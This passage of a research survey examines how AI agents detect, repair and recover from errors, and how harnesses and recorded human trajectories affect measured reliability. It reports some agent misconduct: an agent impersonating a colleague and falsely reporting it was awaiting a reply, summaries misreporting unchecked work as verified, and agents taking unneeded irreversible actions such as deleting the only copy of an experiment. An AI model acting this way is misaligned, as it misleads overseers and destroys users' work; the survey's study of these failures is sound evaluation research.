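*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) adds successful completion as another end state. Reliability is then the chance that a run reaches success before a fatal failure. An agent that finishes in fewer steps has fewer chances to make a fatal error.

Whether an error is repairable or fatal depends on the environment as well as the agent. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how well agents recover from failures, sorts the effects of tool calls into reversible, compensatable and irreversible. Restoring a deleted file from a copy reverses the deletion. A refund compensates for a mistaken charge, but the charge still happened. An agent can't take back a confidential email once the recipient has read it.

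An undo command doesn't by itself make an action reversible. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) lists what a restoration needs: the earlier state, permission to restore it, a tested way to do so, and protection for any work done since. The restoration must also leave out effects that no command can reverse.

Missing feedback can also turn a correct action into an irreversible error. If an agent orders a part, the confirmation gets lost, and the agent assumes the order failed and repeats it, the customer gets two parts. Wang and colleagues report that in UndoBench, simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated an outside effect in 53% of trials.

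### What feedback cannot fix

If an error never shows up in an observation, the agent has no reason to repair it. For example, an agent may break a feature that no test covers and then see every test pass. The error would be easy to undo, but its repair rate in the two-state model is zero, so it counts as fatal. If a tenth of an agent's errors are hidden and the rest are repairable, the 82% figure applies again, this time to runs with no hidden error.

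Agents don't always act on visible evidence of an error. Wang and colleagues had the language model Claude read 95 failed runs by teams of agents and trace each failure to its source. In 68 of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. No human has checked these annotations for consistency, and because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often evidence leads to a successful repair.

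Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent missed such evidence. In a simulated software company, the agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Two accurate observations showed what had gone wrong.

A tool can also return a wrong result that looks normal. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) introduced faults into the tools of six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. Some faults produced an error message, while others changed the result without warning, for example by moving a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. But they reported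 a problem in 26.8% of trials with no added fault, so the 58.8% overstates how often they noticed the wrong value. Asking the models to check every result made no difference. As with the biased sensor, more measurements from the same faulty source would not remove the error.

Notes kept in memory reintroduce the free-run problem in a live run. On long tasks, harnesses often shorten the history by replacing old observations with the model's own summary. After that, the model's information about those steps comes from its own output. Wang and colleagues warn of summaries that turn "not checked" into "verified". Later steps may then rely on a check that nobody made, much as a free run relies on a temperature that nobody measured. Running the check again would replace the note with a real observation. Wang and colleagues' annotator judged that checking beliefs against the environment would have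 caught the error in 41 of the 95 runs, while going back to an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35. In 56, the fault was in a plan, a task description or a stopping rule that the agent would have followed again after going back.

Wrong goals are a separate problem, because feedback can only steer an agent towards the goal it has. A thermostat with a perfect sensor will hold a room at 30 degrees if someone sets it to 30 instead of 20. In ten of the failed runs, a managing agent gave its team a garbled or different task, so the team never received the real question. Accurate tool results could help the team answer the question it was given, but not find out that it was the wrong one.

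### Whether the harness supplies the feedback

A model receives only what the harness adds to its input, so some researchers treat feedback as a property of the surrounding software. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes ordinary training on fixed answers as open-loop, meaning that the model's outputs do not affect what it receives next. In this view, an environment closes the loop because each action changes the next observation.

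In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) call the model open-loop and the harness its controller. They argue that a better model may make fewer errors, but that how the agent responds to an error depends on the harness and doesn't improve with the model.

The study tested three models with three harnesses on 100 programming tasks, running each combination twice. The minimal harness had no automatic retries or checks. The improved one shortened the history and retried failed tool calls. The full one also checked every step, detected repeated actions and could return to earlier states. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved.

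| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness moved scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved them by 2.5 to 5. This is good evidence that the harness matters, but not that it usually matters more than the model. Zhang and colleagues chose models with similar scores on a public ranking and built harnesses to differ, which made a larger harness effect more likely. They therefore limit their claim to models of similar ability. With 100 tasks and two runs, some of the small differences between models may also be due to chance.

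The grid doesn't isolate the effect of feedback either, because the better harnesses also changed several other things. Even with the minimal harness, the agents solved more than half the tasks, so they must already have been reading files and tool results.

How much an agent gains from feedback depends partly on the model that interprets it, so the claim that only the harness determines the response to errors is harder to accept. In Zhang and colleagues' own results, moving from the minimal to the full harness improved GLM-5.1 by 13 points and the other two models by 8.5. In *Feedback Makes Perfect*, Qwen2.5-0.5B made little use of its feedback.

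Part of the disagreement is over what "controller" means. In control engineering, a controller computes the next action from the measurements. By that definition, the model does most of the controlling, and Eslami and Yu give the AI that role in their equations. The harness is more like the sensors and wiring, with some automatic safety checks.

A badly built harness can still do a lot of harm. Wang and colleagues found that a content filter had stopped the coordinating model in 26 of 58 failed runs by one team of agents. In 25 of those 26 runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

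A harness can also present accurate feedback in a way that makes errors more likely. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) studied six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. After a tool call failed, the harness added the call and its error message to the history, as most harnesses do. Among four possible next calls, the probability of repeating the failed one rose from 6% to 54%. About 83% of the effect came from having the text of the call in the input, whatever the message said about it. Replacing the call with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. Deleting the failed attempt made the models repeat the exact call more often, because their input was then the same as before the failure. These models are far smaller than those in most working agents, and the copying effect weakened as the models got larger.

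### Planning inside a learned world model

The comparison with free-run simulation fits much better when an agent plans with a world model, a learned model that predicts how its environment will respond to actions. The agent proposes many sequences of actions, uses the model to predict where each leads, and picks the one with the best predicted score. No real observations arrive during planning, so each prediction is a free run from the latest observation, with the proposed actions as external inputs.

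If the agent carries out part of the plan, observes the result and plans again, the calculation becomes k-step-ahead prediction. Feedback limits how long each free run lasts, but it can't correct a prediction before the agent acts on it.

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, measured free-run error in a world model of a four-legged robot. He trained one version on one-step errors and another on its own multi-step predictions. He used ten 20-second recordings and tested on recordings left out of training. Over 368 steps, or about seven seconds, the version trained on one-step errors had 5.9 times the error of the other. It did worse on all ten recordings, and on the two he examined most closely, it was less accurate than always predicting the average state. But it was slightly more accurate than the other version at predicting a single step ahead on short stretches of data. Engineers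 found the same pattern in tanks and circuits, though Singh's result comes from a single robot and one way of walking.

The robot's actions in this test came from the recordings, so the test was a standard free-run simulation. A planner also proposes actions that nobody recorded, and these can lead to states the training data doesn't cover. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate source of error. A world model could predict every recorded state perfectly and still be badly wrong about the states a planner explores.

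They also prove that if the predicted cost of every candidate plan is within g of its true cost, the chosen plan costs at most 2g more than the best one. Suppose g is 1. Plan A has a predicted cost of 3 and a true cost of 4, while plan B has a predicted cost of 3.1 and a true cost of 2.1. The planner picks A, whose true cost is 1.9 higher than B's. Because the planner always picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost, it tends to pick plans whose cost the model underestimates. An average error over recorded data can hide this problem completely, since one badly underestimated plan is enough to cause a failure.

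You et al. trained world models for two simulated tasks, moving between rooms and pushing an object into place. Across all their runs, the rank correlation between prediction error on recorded data and the planner's success was 0.024, practically none. When they scored multi-step predictions on states the planner reached, the correlation was 0.62. On the pushing task, three models had similar prediction errors, between 0.0089 and 0.0103, but the planner's success rate with them ranged from 78% to 92%.

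Training on multi-step predictions instead of one-step errors raised average success on the pushing task from 84.7% to 91.3%, though one weak run accounts for part of the difference. On the room task it made almost no difference, at 88.7% against 88.0%. You et al. argue that such training makes a model better at running on its own predictions but gives it no new information about states missing from the data. For those states, developers need to collect new recordings or make the planner avoid plans that go far beyond the existing recordings.

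## How often agents notice and repair their own errors

An agent's success on a long task depends heavily on its recovery rate, the share of its errors that it repairs in the same run. Published figures range from below 1% to 72%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers count as an error or a repair.

### Detection, localization and repair

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) separates three abilities: detection (recognizing that something is wrong), localization (finding the step that caused it), and repair (fixing it, which Li calls correction). An agent that sees a failing test has detected an error, but it may then look in the wrong file or write a fix that doesn't work.

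Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, give an example of an agent repairing its own error during a flight search. At step 3 the agent selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, and at step 4 it typed "SEA" there. It noticed the problem at step 5, two steps after the error, and reopened the airline's site to resume the search at step 8, five steps after the error.

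Duan and colleagues count an error as repaired once the obstacle it caused is gone, even if the agent doesn't finish the task. Some other researchers count an error as repaired only if the agent completes the whole task, and others only if the agent returns to the state before the error.

### Errors in ordinary runs

Duan and colleagues collected 1,259 recorded agent runs. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every annotation. On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in desktop applications and browsers, agents repaired 659 of 1,202 errors, or 54.8%. On a set of web tasks, they repaired 66 of 201, or 32.8%. The web runs all came from one agent built on GPT-5, so the tasks may not explain the whole difference.

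Repairs were usually quick. The median time from the start of an error to its repair was two steps on OSWorld and three on the web tasks, and the slowest repairs took 78 and 48 steps respectively. Agents typically noticed an error after about one step, but the time from noticing to repair varied much more. In 172 of the 725 repairs, the annotators found no visible sign that the agent had recognized the error. For example, an agent might stop switching between two product pages and choose the right product without mentioning the loop.

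The medians cover only errors that agents repaired. Of all 1,202 OSWorld errors, agents repaired at least 300 (25%) within two steps and left 543 (45%) unrepaired when the run ended.

A constant chance of repair at each step, as in the break-and-repair formula, doesn't fit these times. If agents repaired half of the remaining errors every two steps, fewer than one error in 100 billion would last 78 steps. Some errors must be much harder to repair than others, or the chance of repair must fall as an error gets older.

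Agents did no better when they repaired only some of their errors than when they repaired none. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they repaired every annotated error, 18.0% when they repaired only some, and 20.6% when they repaired none. These figures don't prove that repair caused the successes, because easier tasks may also produce errors that are easier to repair.

After repairing one error, agents repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type in the same run, but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked before. Another possible reason is that the types of error an agent has already repaired tend to be easier to repair.

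*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) reports a much lower rate for Qwen3-8B, a small model, on two benchmarks of multi-turn tool use. GPT-5.6 Terra judged which steps contained errors and whether the agent later repaired them. The agent made errors in 19.5% of its steps and recovered from 18.7% of those. It corrected every error in 14.2% of the runs that had errors.

Agents had similar recovery rates per step on the two benchmarks, 19.2% on the first and 17.5% on the second, but the share of fully corrected runs fell from 18.0% on the first to 3.4% on the second. Errors were more frequent on the second benchmark, at 28.7% of steps against 16.3%. If an agent has an independent 18% chance of repairing each error, it will repair both errors in a two-error run only about 3% of the time.

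Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, command-line work and bioinformatics. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. Agents recovered, meaning they still completed the task, in 30.5% of runs with a mistake. In 38.5%, language-model judges found no sign that the agent ever recognized the mistake.

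Noticing a mistake was neither necessary nor sufficient for success. The software agents overlooked their first mistake 76% of the time but still completed the task 72% of the time. The command-line agents usually noticed theirs, yet completed the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Software tests can expose a mistake that the agent's reasoning missed and confirm that it has been fixed.

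### Agents placed in a faulty state

Agents are hard to compare in ordinary runs because each makes different errors. In a takeover test, the evaluator replays a failed run to some number of steps past the mistake, then lets an agent continue without telling it that anything is wrong. The history comes from a recording, as in a one-step test, but everything after the takeover is a rollout.

In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 1,216 such cases from agents' failures on OSWorld. The table shows how often (in percent) some of the tested agents completed the task and how often they recognized the error immediately after taking over.

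| Agent | Completed, takeover right after the error | Completed, takeover five steps later | Recognized the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 5.1 | 23.4 | 11.2 | 33.9 |
| GPT 5.1 with Jedi-7B | 55.8 | 29.1 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 55.1 | 33.5 | 65.4 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 45.5 | 25.9 | 50.3 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 28.7 | 10.4 | 5.9 |

Jedi-7B is a model that locates buttons and fields on a screen. Adding it to GPT 5.1 hardly changed how often the agent recognized an error, but more than doubled how often it succeeded. GPT 5.1 alone probably failed mainly because it couldn't click accurately enough to carry out a repair or finish the task.

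*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses longer tasks that span several applications. It uses 619 failed runs by six agents to create 2,250 faulty desktop states, each 0 to 25 steps after the mistake. Each agent resumes its own failed runs, with three attempts of up to 100 further steps.

The highest awareness rate was 44.0%, for Claude Opus 4.8 when it took over the task five steps after the mistake. No other agent reached 33% at any takeover point. Claude's rate probably rests on few cases, since some of its other percentages match fractions with small denominators, such as 1/13 and 3/11. GPT 5.5 had the highest completion rate. When it took over 20 steps after the mistake, it finished 25.5% of tasks in at least one of three attempts, while Claude's completion rate never exceeded 7.7% at any takeover point.

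Recognizing the error helped only a little. On average across the six agents, 15.6% of attempts succeeded when the agent recognized the error and 12.2% when it didn't. Agents often identified a problem but left the damaged files or data as they were, or repaired only some of the consequences.

Many of these errors were hard to see. The median delay before an error became evident was 17 steps, and in 60% of cases the evidence first appeared at the run's final step. The agents could see only the 20 most recent screenshots. When the takeover point moved from 20 to 25 steps after the mistake, GPT 5.5's awareness rose from 16.2% to 21.0%, but its completion rate fell from 25.5% to 18.9%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the consequences had become easier to notice (detection, in Li's terms), while the cause had become harder to find (localization) because its screenshot had dropped out of the agent's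 history.

An awareness rate of at most 44% doesn't contradict the 54.8% recovery rate on OSWorld. Hu and colleagues used only failed runs and defined the mistake as one the agent hadn't undone, which excluded every error that an agent repaired in its original run. Duan and colleagues counted those repairs as successes.

### Planted errors

An evaluator can also create the error. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, started from runs in which an agent completed its task on OSWorld or a similar Windows benchmark. They replayed the actions several times to check that the result was always the same. They then stopped a replay partway, let a separate policy take the run off course for a few steps, and gave the agent up to ten steps to recover.

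Recovery here means returning to the state before the error. The screen has to match, and replaying the rest of the original actions has to complete the task. The replay can reveal a change that a screenshot wouldn't show, such as an altered settings file. But an agent that works around the error without returning to the earlier state also fails the test, though Duan and colleagues would count that as a repair.

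When the agents carried on with the task, even EvoCUA-32B, the strongest open model tested, recovered in less than 1% of cases on average. Telling the agents to return to the earlier state and showing them a picture of it raised recovery by about 18 percentage points on average across the models. Without instructions, agents may therefore fail to recover mostly because they seldom try to go back.

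Better recovery had little effect on how many whole tasks agents completed. With a recovery step added, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from completing 70.3% of OSWorld tasks to 71.8%, and EvoCUA-32B went from 54.9% to 51.6%. Both changes are about as large as the variation between runs, so neither is clear evidence of an effect. Bang and colleagues found that an agent sometimes continued as if it were back in the earlier state when it wasn't.

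When evaluators plant an error, they know exactly where it began and that recovery is possible. But planted errors may not be typical of the errors agents make on their own. Hu and colleagues traced only 19.1% of their agents' failures to execution errors such as wrong clicks, compared with an estimated 71.2% in GUI-Reflection, a training set with injected errors. Wrong clicks are easier to notice because they usually show on the next screen, while records chosen from the wrong year can look normal.

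### Why the figures can't be averaged

| Study | Errors included | What counts as recovery | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duan and colleagues, OSWorld | All annotated errors | Obstacle removed | 54.8% |
| Duan and colleagues, web | All annotated errors | Obstacle removed | 32.8% |
| Li and Cai | All erroneous steps | Repair found by a model judge | 18.7% |
| Rahman and colleagues | First mistake in each run | Task completed | 30.5% |
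| Hu and colleagues | Unrepaired errors from the agent's own failed runs | Task completed in one of three attempts | 0% to 25.5% |
| Bang and colleagues, EvoCUA-32B | Planted errors | Return to the earlier state | Below 1% |

How recovery is defined can change the measured rate, even on the same runs. In Rahman and colleagues' data, the step after a wrong step was correct 59.6% of the time in software engineering and 41.9% in command-line work. The two fields would look fairly similar if a correct next step counted as recovery, but judged by task completion, the recovery rates are 72% and 19%.

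The overall 30.5% also depends on the mix of tasks, because nearly three quarters of the runs were command-line work. Weighting software and command-line tasks equally, and leaving out bioinformatics, would raise it to about 45%.

Evaluators also have to choose whether to count the later steps that an error makes wrong. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), people labeled 8,509 steps under the rule that after an agent makes an error, every later step that depends on it is also wrong until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. Suppose an agent makes two errors. It repairs the first immediately but never repairs the second, and ten later steps depend on the second. Its recovery rate is one in two if the evaluator counts only the original errors, but one in 12 if the evaluator counts every wrong step.

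Step accuracy has a similar problem. Of the five models that Fan and colleagues used to generate runs, Qwen3-4B completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps. It gave up early on difficult tasks, before it had made many wrong steps.

A measured recovery rate also depends on how accurately the judge identifies errors. Rahman and colleagues asked six frontier models to find the first mistake in a run. The highest success rates were 26.8% on software runs and 32.3% on command-line runs. Li and Cai used a newer judge that wasn't in this test and may be more accurate, but a recovery rate based only on a model's judgment still needs some human checking.

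### Self-correction without outside signals

Most of the agents above could see a screen, an error message or a test result. But Rahman and colleagues found that when nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their first mistake only about one time in seven.

Li tested self-correction on 500 school mathematics problems. Each model solved the problems once, then reviewed its wrong answers. In one test it judged whether its solution was correct, and in a separate test it checked the solution and corrected any errors.

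| Model | Correct at first | Errors detected | Errors corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 17 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 15 of 148 | 43 of 148 |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 137 of 168 | 45 of 168 |

Claude corrected more errors than it detected, probably because solving a problem again can give the right answer even if the model never recognizes the old mistake. The detection figures are hard to interpret because Li included only wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would score 100%. For the same reason, the correction figures leave out right answers that the model would have changed to wrong ones on a second attempt.

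Li also gave each model its own guess at where the error was. Corrections fell from 45 to 26 for GPT-3.5 and from 43 to 19 for Claude, perhaps because many of the guesses were wrong. DeepSeek's corrections rose from 5 to 8, although Li writes that the hints hurt all three models.

DeepSeek was the most accurate model and corrected the smallest share of its errors. Li proposes that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem, which are harder to correct than slips in arithmetic. The evidence for this is weak. With three more corrections, DeepSeek would have matched GPT-3.5's rate, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (6% to 35% for DeepSeek and 20% to 34% for GPT-3.5). The models also classified their own errors, and all three models are now old.

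Duan and colleagues found the opposite pattern. On OSWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6%. On tasks where all three tested models made errors, the figures were 64.4% and 43.8%. These agents had feedback from the screen, however, so the result doesn't directly test Li's claim.

A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. A strong agent fails mostly on hard tasks, so the errors in its failed runs may be hard to repair even if it is good at repairing errors in general. This could explain why Claude Opus 4.8 and EvoCUA-32B had similar best completion rates on their own failed runs (7.7% and 6.4%), even though Claude completed 68.9% of the source tasks from a clean start and EvoCUA completed 18.1%.

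An evaluator can separate an agent's skill at repairing errors from the difficulty of those errors by giving two agents the same faulty states. Hu and colleagues did this with a 35-billion-parameter model that they had trained on successful recoveries. When the trained model took over right after Kimi-K3's mistakes, it completed 16.6% of the tasks, while Kimi-K3 completed 11.6%. From a clean start, the trained model completed 24.5% of the source tasks and Kimi-K3 completed 66.9%. Repairing errors in a task is evidently a different skill from doing the task well, and training can improve error repair.

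### Restoring an earlier state

An agent can return to a state saved before an error instead of repairing the error step by step. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the agent's history and working files each time the model makes a decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks an earlier point and writes a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the history and files from that point and adds the note.

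In one task, the agent had to repair a software library and catalog a set of files, six of them deliberately malformed. A wrong setting overwrote those six. An agent without AgentRewind created new malformed files, but they didn't match the originals. An agent that restarted from scratch got the originals back but lost its library repairs. The agent with AgentRewind returned to the moment before cataloging, which restored the files and kept the repairs. It then used the right setting.

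On 82 engineering tasks, AgentRewind raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. The gain on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. Zhuang and colleagues also continued each of 50 stuck runs with and without AgentRewind. The agent completed 30% of them with it and 8% without it.

Restoring only part of the state can be worse than restoring nothing. When the system restored the history but not the files, success fell to 43.9%, compared with 62.2% without any rewinding. The agent's history then no longer matched its files. A similar mismatch occurred in the planning-grid test, where correcting the history hurt the agents' performance while the wrong value stayed in the grid.

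After each submission on the 82 tasks, an automatic checker described the first requirement the work failed to meet, so these results don't show that agents can detect errors unaided. AgentRewind mainly helps agents repair errors once something else has revealed them.

The system also can't undo anything outside the working files, such as a network request. Wang and colleagues warn that a restored agent may repeat a payment it has already made. Ordinary software can prevent this by attaching a key to each request, so that the recipient ignores duplicates. But a language model writes the request again, perhaps in a different form, so the new key may not match.

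A benchmark may not count irreversible damage as failure. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. In one run, an agent that had run out of disk space deleted the only copy of a long experiment, and the benchmark still scored the task as solved. The two model judges agreed least on unsafe actions, so the count is uncertain.

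### Recording repairs so that they predict long runs

Two agents with the same recovery rate can perform very differently on long tasks. Suppose agents A and B each err on 2% of the steps they take while their work is right, and each repairs 56% of its errors within 20 steps. A repairs those errors immediately and never repairs the rest. B has a 4% chance of repairing any error at each step, however old the error is.

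| Steps | A's work is right | B's work is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 41% | 67% |
| 500 | 1.2% | 67% |

A and B look the same in a test that follows each error for 20 steps and reports only the recovery rate. To predict long runs, an evaluator has to record when each error began and when the agent repaired it. For unrepaired errors, the record should include how many more steps the agent had and whether repair was still possible. Duan and colleagues' data come closest to such a record, but their labels don't separate permanent damage from errors that the agent might have repaired with more time.

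The evaluator also needs the rate of new errors, including those the agent introduces while trying to fix something. The evaluator should measure both rates across all runs, because failed runs alone leave out many successful repairs. The measurements should cover both early and late parts of long runs, since self-conditioning may make new errors more frequent once the history contains old ones.

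Finally, evaluators should record what revealed each error. A recovery rate measured on software tasks with good tests is weak evidence of how often agents recover in work where nothing checks the result. Evaluators can use these records to predict the success rate on longer tasks, then run some of those tasks to check the prediction.

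## Scoring computer-use agents on recorded human trajectories

A computer-use agent operates a phone or computer through its screen by clicking, scrolling and typing. Developers often test these agents on recordings of people doing similar tasks, because recordings are easy to reuse and show every agent the same screens. This comes closer to measuring one-step error than any other common way of testing agents. Many of these agents have also been scored on live runs, so there is some evidence on how well scores on recordings predict scores on live runs.

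### How the scoring works

Suppose a recording shows a person setting an alarm for 6 pm in eight steps. At each step, the model receives the recorded screenshot and a list of the person's earlier actions, and the evaluator compares the model's next action with the person's. If the person tapped "Alarms" at step 3 and the model taps "Timer", the evaluator marks that step wrong. At step 4 the model still receives the alarm page, because the person opened it.

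*OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentNetBench, a benchmark of 100 recorded desktop tasks in which the rules for a match depend on the action. A click counts if it lands inside a box drawn around the target. Typed text has to be close to the person's text, and a keyboard shortcut has to be identical. The agent also has to declare the task finished at exactly the right step.

Evaluators often report two scores, type match and exact match. Type match is the share of steps where the model chose the right kind of action, such as a click. Exact match, which earlier sections call step accuracy, is the share where it also chose the right target or text. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, report both in GUIEvalKit, their toolkit for testing phone agents.

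Recorded benchmarks differ in how much help they give the agent. AndroidControl, a set of recorded phone tasks, has an easy version that describes the required action at every step and a hard version that gives only the overall goal. *UItron* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agent UI-TARS-7B got 90.8% of steps right on the easy version and 72.5% on the hard one.

Scores from different papers may not be comparable even on the same data. Zeng and colleagues list UI-TARS-7B at 87.0% on GUI Odyssey, a set of phone tasks that span several apps, while Qu and colleagues measured 68.8% for a version called UI-TARS-7B-SFT. Differences in prompts, matching rules or test subsets could each explain part of the gap.

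### What the reset hides

Returning the agent to the recording after every step removes the consequences of a wrong action. Wang and colleagues found that their agents sometimes failed a live task because they changed a setting correctly but did not click "Save". On a 15-step recording, the same omission would count as one wrong step, for a score of 93%.

The next recorded screen can also reveal the correct answer to the previous step. If the task is to delete a recipe for lentil soup and the model taps the wrong recipe, the next screenshot still shows the lentil soup page, and the model only has to find the delete button. This resembles the star-graph puzzle, where the correct first move in the training text made all the later moves easy.

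A recording can even reveal the answer to the current step. If the screenshot is taken at the instant of a click, the mouse pointer is already over the correct button. Wang and colleagues avoid this by searching backward from when the mouse began to move and using the last frame that looks different.

Averaging over steps can also hide failures on the steps that matter most. On AgentNetBench, the agent Aguvis-7B matched 52.4% of steps overall but never declared a task finished at the right point, so it cannot have fully matched any task. These declarations make up only about 8% of the benchmark's actions, so this failure barely affects the average.

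### When a different action would also work

Scoring against recordings can also be too harsh. Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, note that recorded datasets show only one way to carry out an instruction when there may be several. One live task in the OpenCUA tests was to reopen the last closed browser tab. The agent sometimes pressed Ctrl+Shift+T, which takes one step, and sometimes went through the history menu, which takes many. Scoring against a recording of either route would count the first action of the other as an error.

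Some actions that don't match the recording are merely redundant. In an example from Qu and colleagues, the task was to search for hotels in London. The results were already on the screen, and the recorded action was to scroll down. In one attempt, the model chose to press Enter, apparently to run the search again. This scored zero for both type and exact match, although it would probably have done no harm on a live phone.

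These mismatches add up quickly if the evaluator requires every step to match. Suppose an agent never makes a real mistake but has a 10% chance at each step of choosing a valid action that differs from the recorded one. It would complete every task when run live, but would fully match the recordings on 59% of five-step tasks and 12% of 20-step tasks.

Zeng and colleagues tested agents both ways on popular Chinese phone apps. Their recorded test had 109 tasks and 545 steps, an average of five per task. The table shows percentages, and the third column is the step score raised to the fifth power.

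| Model | Steps matched | Predicted from steps | Tasks fully matched | Live tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UI-TARS-7B | 75.1 | 23.9 | 22.4 | not tested |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.4 | 27.8 | 29.3 | 38.9 |
| UI-TARS-72B | 80.5 | 33.8 | 32.8 | not tested |
| UItron-7B | 82.7 | 38.7 | 40.5 | 44.4 |
| UItron-72B | 84.1 | 42.1 | 47.4 | 54.1 |

The formula pⁿ predicts the recorded task scores to within about five points. Under recorded scoring, the agent can't repair a mismatch and a single mismatch fails the task, so two of the formula's assumptions hold automatically.

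All three models that also ran live scored higher in the live test than on the recordings. The UItron figures are hard to interpret because the live versions had extra training. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which rose from 29.3% to 38.9%, gives a cleaner comparison, but still an imperfect one. The live test kept only 86 of the 109 tasks, because automatic login caused problems in some apps, and GPT-4o judged whether each run succeeded. With so few tasks, chance could also explain part of the difference.

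Zeng and colleagues attribute the higher live score to recovery, because a live agent can go back after a wrong step. Valid actions that differ from the recorded ones would also raise the live score. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator would have to check how many successful live runs contained a real error.

### Recorded and live scores compared

The table gives two percentage scores for each of six models that Qu and colleagues compared. The first is exact match, averaged over recorded datasets. The second is the success rate on AndroidWorld, a live benchmark of 116 phone tasks.

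| Model | Recorded steps matched | Live tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 54.5 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 56.7 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 60.4 | 47.6 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 65.5 | 66.4 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 71.0 | 67.0 |
| UI-Venus-Navi-72B | 74.1 | 65.9 |

The first two models differ by about two points on the recordings, but the one that scores lower there leads by 39 points on live tasks. UI-Venus-Navi-72B leads GUI-Owl-7B by almost nine points on recorded steps but is level with it on live tasks.

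These gaps reflect differences in the test material as well as the difference between single steps and whole runs. The recorded steps and live tasks involve different apps, and two of the recorded datasets are in Chinese. The score for Qwen2.5-VL-3B also needs checking, because its figures in the paper's main results are identical to those of UI-TARS-2B-SFT in five of six columns, which may be a copying error.

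Written reasoning may explain some of the reversals. Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, which reasons before it acts, scored lower on recordings but higher live than the larger Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which doesn't. Qu and colleagues found that reasoning often lowered recorded scores. It helped on steps where the model was unreliable without it, but made the model less consistent on steps it usually got right. When models had eight attempts at a step and needed only one match, they scored higher with reasoning. A live run is more forgiving than a single recorded attempt, so reasoning may have the same advantage there.

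The desktop results are more orderly. Wang and colleagues scored agents on AgentNetBench and live on OSWorld, with a limit of 15 steps per task.

| Model | Recorded steps matched | Live tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0 | 4.4 |
| OpenAI CUA | 73.1 | 26.0 |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2 | 24.3 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1 | 29.7 |

They describe the relation as a power law, with live success proportional to a fixed power of the step score. The best-fitting power for these five models is about 13, so a 1% relative increase in step score goes with a relative increase of about 13% in live success. We would expect a steep curve from pⁿ for tasks of a dozen or so steps.

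The curve can't hold for much higher step scores, because it would predict more than 100% live success above a step score of about 85%. Its exact shape is also uncertain, since the models form two separate groups: two general-purpose models below 5% live success and three specialized models above 24%. Of the specialized models, OpenAI CUA has higher live success than OpenCUA-7B despite a lower step score. The OpenCUA models were trained on recordings from the same collection as the benchmark, which probably raised their step scores.

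Wang and colleagues expect the relation to hold mainly when agents are allowed few steps. Scoring on recorded trajectories measures only the agent's first choice at each point, while an agent with more steps can correct a poor one.

### Semi-online histories

When a model is scored on a recording in the ordinary way, the history it receives describes the person's actions. In a live run, the history contains the model's own actions and often its reasoning. *UI-S1* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that this difference is one reason agents with high step scores fail on live tasks. It proposes a score called Semi-Online Performance (SOP), which keeps the recorded screens but fills the history with the model's own output. As long as the model's action matches the recorded one, the evaluator shows the next recorded screen. The test stops at the first mismatch, because the recording doesn't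 contain the screen that the model's action would have produced.

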